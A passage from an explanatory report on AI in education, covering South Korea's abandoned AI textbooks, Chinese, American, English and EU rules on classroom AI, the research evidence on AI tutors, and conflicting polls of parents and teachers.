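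State auditors blamed the AI textbooks' problems on the rush to introduce them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program* reports that the education ministry decided on the textbooks in seven internal meetings without consulting parents, pupils or teachers. The ministry gave publishers key technical standards only months after inviting them to submit products, so they had to redesign their systems. It first planned to make the textbooks compulsory, then left the choice to schools two months before the launch.

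Even schools that chose South Korea's AI textbooks hardly used them. Between March and the end of May 2025, only 8.1% of their pupils used the textbooks on more than ten days, and 60% never logged in. Of 513 teachers surveyed, 85.5% had never used them or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that they were just paper textbooks in digital form. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* reports that 37% of schools adopted them. If pupils at those schools were typical of their grades, only about 3% of the pupils the government intended the textbooks for used them on more than ten days.

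South Korea's parliament stripped AI textbooks of their official textbook status on 4 August 2025. Principals can still choose them as supplementary material, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reports that schools lost the government funding and that use was expected to fall to 2–3%. Privacy International reports only that adoption dropped below 20%. Without the change, subscriptions would have cost an estimated 1.07 trillion won in 2028, more than three times the 2025 figure.

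In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a lawsuit by two publishers over the switch to voluntary adoption, and the publishers were considering an appeal, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). In November, South Korea's Electronic Times reported that education-technology firms had cut developers and were holding back on hiring.

The government still wants AI in schools, but it now puts more emphasis on teaching about AI. The ministry's August 2026 plan would raise the number of schools with a focus on AI from 3,307 to 4,000 in 2027, expand teacher training and introduce an AI system to support assessment by 2029. The ministry has announced that teachers are writing textbooks for 16 AI subjects, for use from March 2028.

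South Korea is also turning to general chatbots, though only for university students. *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* (안, 2026) reports that the state will put about 20 billion won into shared subscriptions from March 2027, so that students don't need to pay for the better versions. Divided among more than two million students, that is under 10,000 won (about $7) each, far less than the price of a year's subscription. The plan therefore depends on large discounts, other funding or many students not using it.

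### China and the United States

China's guidelines from May 2025 set limits on AI use by age. Primary pupils may not work alone with open-ended AI that generates text or images, though a teacher may use it with the class. Middle-school pupils may examine how AI reasons and where it goes wrong, and high-school pupils may use it for research projects. Pupils of any age may not hand in AI-generated work as their own, and teachers may not let AI take over their teaching. Local authorities keep lists of approved tools.

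These are mostly rules for schools, and a child with a parent's phone can easily ignore them. The county study that found large exam losses surveyed students in June 2025, a month after the guidelines came out, so it can't show whether they helped. The education ministry also warned families before this year's university entrance exam about advertisements claiming that AI could predict the questions, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026).

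In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025. It set up a White House task force, called for partnerships with companies and told the Department of Education to prioritize AI in teacher-training grants. In July 2025 the department told schools they could spend existing federal grants on AI teaching materials, tutoring and advice about college and careers. The order brought no new money from Congress. States and districts still decide what happens in class, so New York and Los Angeles could restrict AI in the same month that Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reported that Miami-Dade had given Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, about five times as many as in Estonia's entire first year.

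Teachers' use of AI has far outpaced their training. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, quoted in the National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), 60% of American teachers had used AI for work, but only 18% had received any formal guidance.

### Conditions on the tools

England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and strengthened them a year later. Suppliers should filter harmful content, alert schools to worrying conversations, protect pupils' data and test their products before schools use them. The 2026 version also covers children's thinking and emotions. Products should offer hints and steps before a full answer, and should avoid flattering pupils or encouraging them to depend on the product emotionally. Suppliers aren't legally required to follow this guidance, but schools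 have legal duties to keep children safe and can refuse to buy products that don't meet it.

The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it decides school or university admissions, assesses what students have learned, determines what level of education they should get or monitors tests for cheating. From 2 December 2027, providers of such systems will have to control risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The Act's ban on using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

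Because the rules depend on who uses a system and why, the same essay can fall inside or outside them:

| Who uses AI on a student's essay | Do the high-risk duties apply from December 2027? |
|---|---|
| A university, to score applicants | Yes |
| A school, with software that marks the essay and chooses the next exercise | Probably |
| A teacher, who pastes it into a general chatbot and records the mark it gives | Probably, and the school may take on the provider's duties because it changed what the chatbot was for |
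| A mother, who asks the same chatbot for a mark before her daughter hands it in | No |

The mother's use isn't covered because nobody is making an official decision about her daughter, and because the Act doesn't put duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company behind the chatbot also didn't offer it as a grading system. A chatbot that suggests which university to apply to doesn't decide who is admitted either, however much the family relies on it.

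England's standards leave the same gap, since they cover products that schools use. At home, data protection law still applies, the makers of large general models have separate duties under the AI Act, and a chatbot has to make clear that it is an AI. But none of these rules requires a general chatbot to give hints before answers or to state a grant limit correctly, so parents have to check for these things themselves, as a careful school would when choosing a product.

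### The case for adoption, tested

Supporters of adoption argue that since students already use chatbots and will continue to, they should do so with a teacher and a tool that makes them think. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), 90% of Estonian upper-secondary students had used AI for studying by early 2024, while 47% of teachers had never used it in their work ten months later.

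The trials of AI tutors partly support this, since the clearest gains came from lessons in which teachers set a time and a task. Estonia leaves the amount of use to teachers and students, and most of the invited students didn't use the app in a given month. So the Estonian app may not produce the gains seen in supervised trials, and the teaching around it may matter more. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports on the latest round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Scores were lower where chatbots wrote students' essays, unless lessons had taught the students to check the result. PISA compares students at one point in time, so the difference might arise because better schools are more likely to teach checking.

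Better evidence is coming. By November 2026 AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies, up from 20 in Stanford's earlier survey. Five of the new studies are the first of student tools in American schools. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces randomised trials for spring and summer 2027. One will give 13- and 14-year-olds Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework for six weeks. Another will have pupils revise science with a guided chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or no AI, then test them without help one to two weeks later. The third will test how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. The homework trial should be the most useful for families, because most research on tutoring modes has taken place in class.

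Advocates also promise equal access, but in Korea, leaving adoption to schools produced a regional split. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*, 98% of schools in conservative Daegu used an AI textbook in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong. Estonia avoided this split by inviting every school at once, though that didn't ensure every school could use the offer. Paid versions may also create inequality if they teach better, and Korea's subsidy for students is based on the assumption that they do.

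Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, argued at the launch that the country's competitiveness depends on preparing young people for AI, according to Euronews (2025). Testing this would require following students into work, and no programme has done so. Skill at using current chatbots also goes out of date quickly. Being able to tell when a chatbot's answer about chemistry is wrong will probably still be useful in ten years, and students gain that ability mainly by learning chemistry.

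The best evidence for adoption concerns teachers. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, conclude from controlled studies that AI cut the time teachers spent planning without making their lessons worse. Estonian teachers reported saving 1.8 hours a week on average, or about 63 hours over a 35-week school year, though they estimated this themselves in a survey by the programme. In Korea, teachers complained of heavier workloads. But teachers can save time on planning without any pupil using a chatbot, so this evidence doesn't settle whether children should have access to one.

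### Advocates with something to gain

OpenAI supplies the model for Estonia's student app, helped build the app and is a partner in the trial that will evaluate it. University researchers lead the trial. If they need the chat records, OpenAI's involvement may be hard to avoid, but independent researchers should be able to check the data and analysis. Entrepreneurs and companies such as the telecoms firm Telia also back the programme, and some of them would benefit from a workforce used to AI.

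The Korean textbook publishers had invested about 800 billion won. In August 2025, as parliament was about to vote, their trade association reported that more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful (Financial News, *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"*, 2025). The auditors' much less favorable figures don't contradict this, because teachers who had given up on the textbooks weren't active users. If 14.5% of teachers kept using the textbooks, as the auditors found, and three quarters of those found them useful, then about 11% of all teachers did.

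### What parents and teachers say

Polls of American parents in 2026 give different levels of support for AI in schools, partly because they ask different questions:

| Commissioned by | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union, which campaigns on education | 1,527 parents, May to June | Is it important that the school focuses next year on teaching students to use AI effectively? | 63% said yes |
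| National School Choice Awareness Foundation, which promotes school choice | 2,053 parents, July | How much should schools use AI? | 47% active use, 30% limited or moderate use, 19% little or none |

The first question is about teaching students how to use AI, and offers no alternative use of the time. A parent who wants her son to learn how chatbots go wrong, but doesn't want one in his maths lessons, could say yes and choose "limited" in the second poll. The National Parents Union uses its result to argue that "a ban is not a plan". In its figures, 95% of parents want schools to focus on academic needs, and 88% want schools to tell them if their child will use AI.

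The National School Choice Awareness Foundation's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026) bases its headline on the 47% of parents who want active use of AI plus the 30% who want limited or moderate use. An opponent of AI could add the same 30% to the 19% who want even less and report that about half of parents want moderate use at most. The foundation also stresses that 78% of parents consider a school's approach to AI when comparing schools, which helps its case for letting parents choose. Yet only 4% named AI as their biggest worry about the new school year, compared with 38% for school safety.

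Teachers' answers depend on whether a poll asks about their own use of AI or their students'. In the Estonian programme's spring survey, 95% of nearly 800 teachers had used AI in their work, while most of the American teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll were critical of how students used it. Many teachers probably do both. Estonian students seem to share some of the doubt. AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 of them, and the point they made most often was that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).
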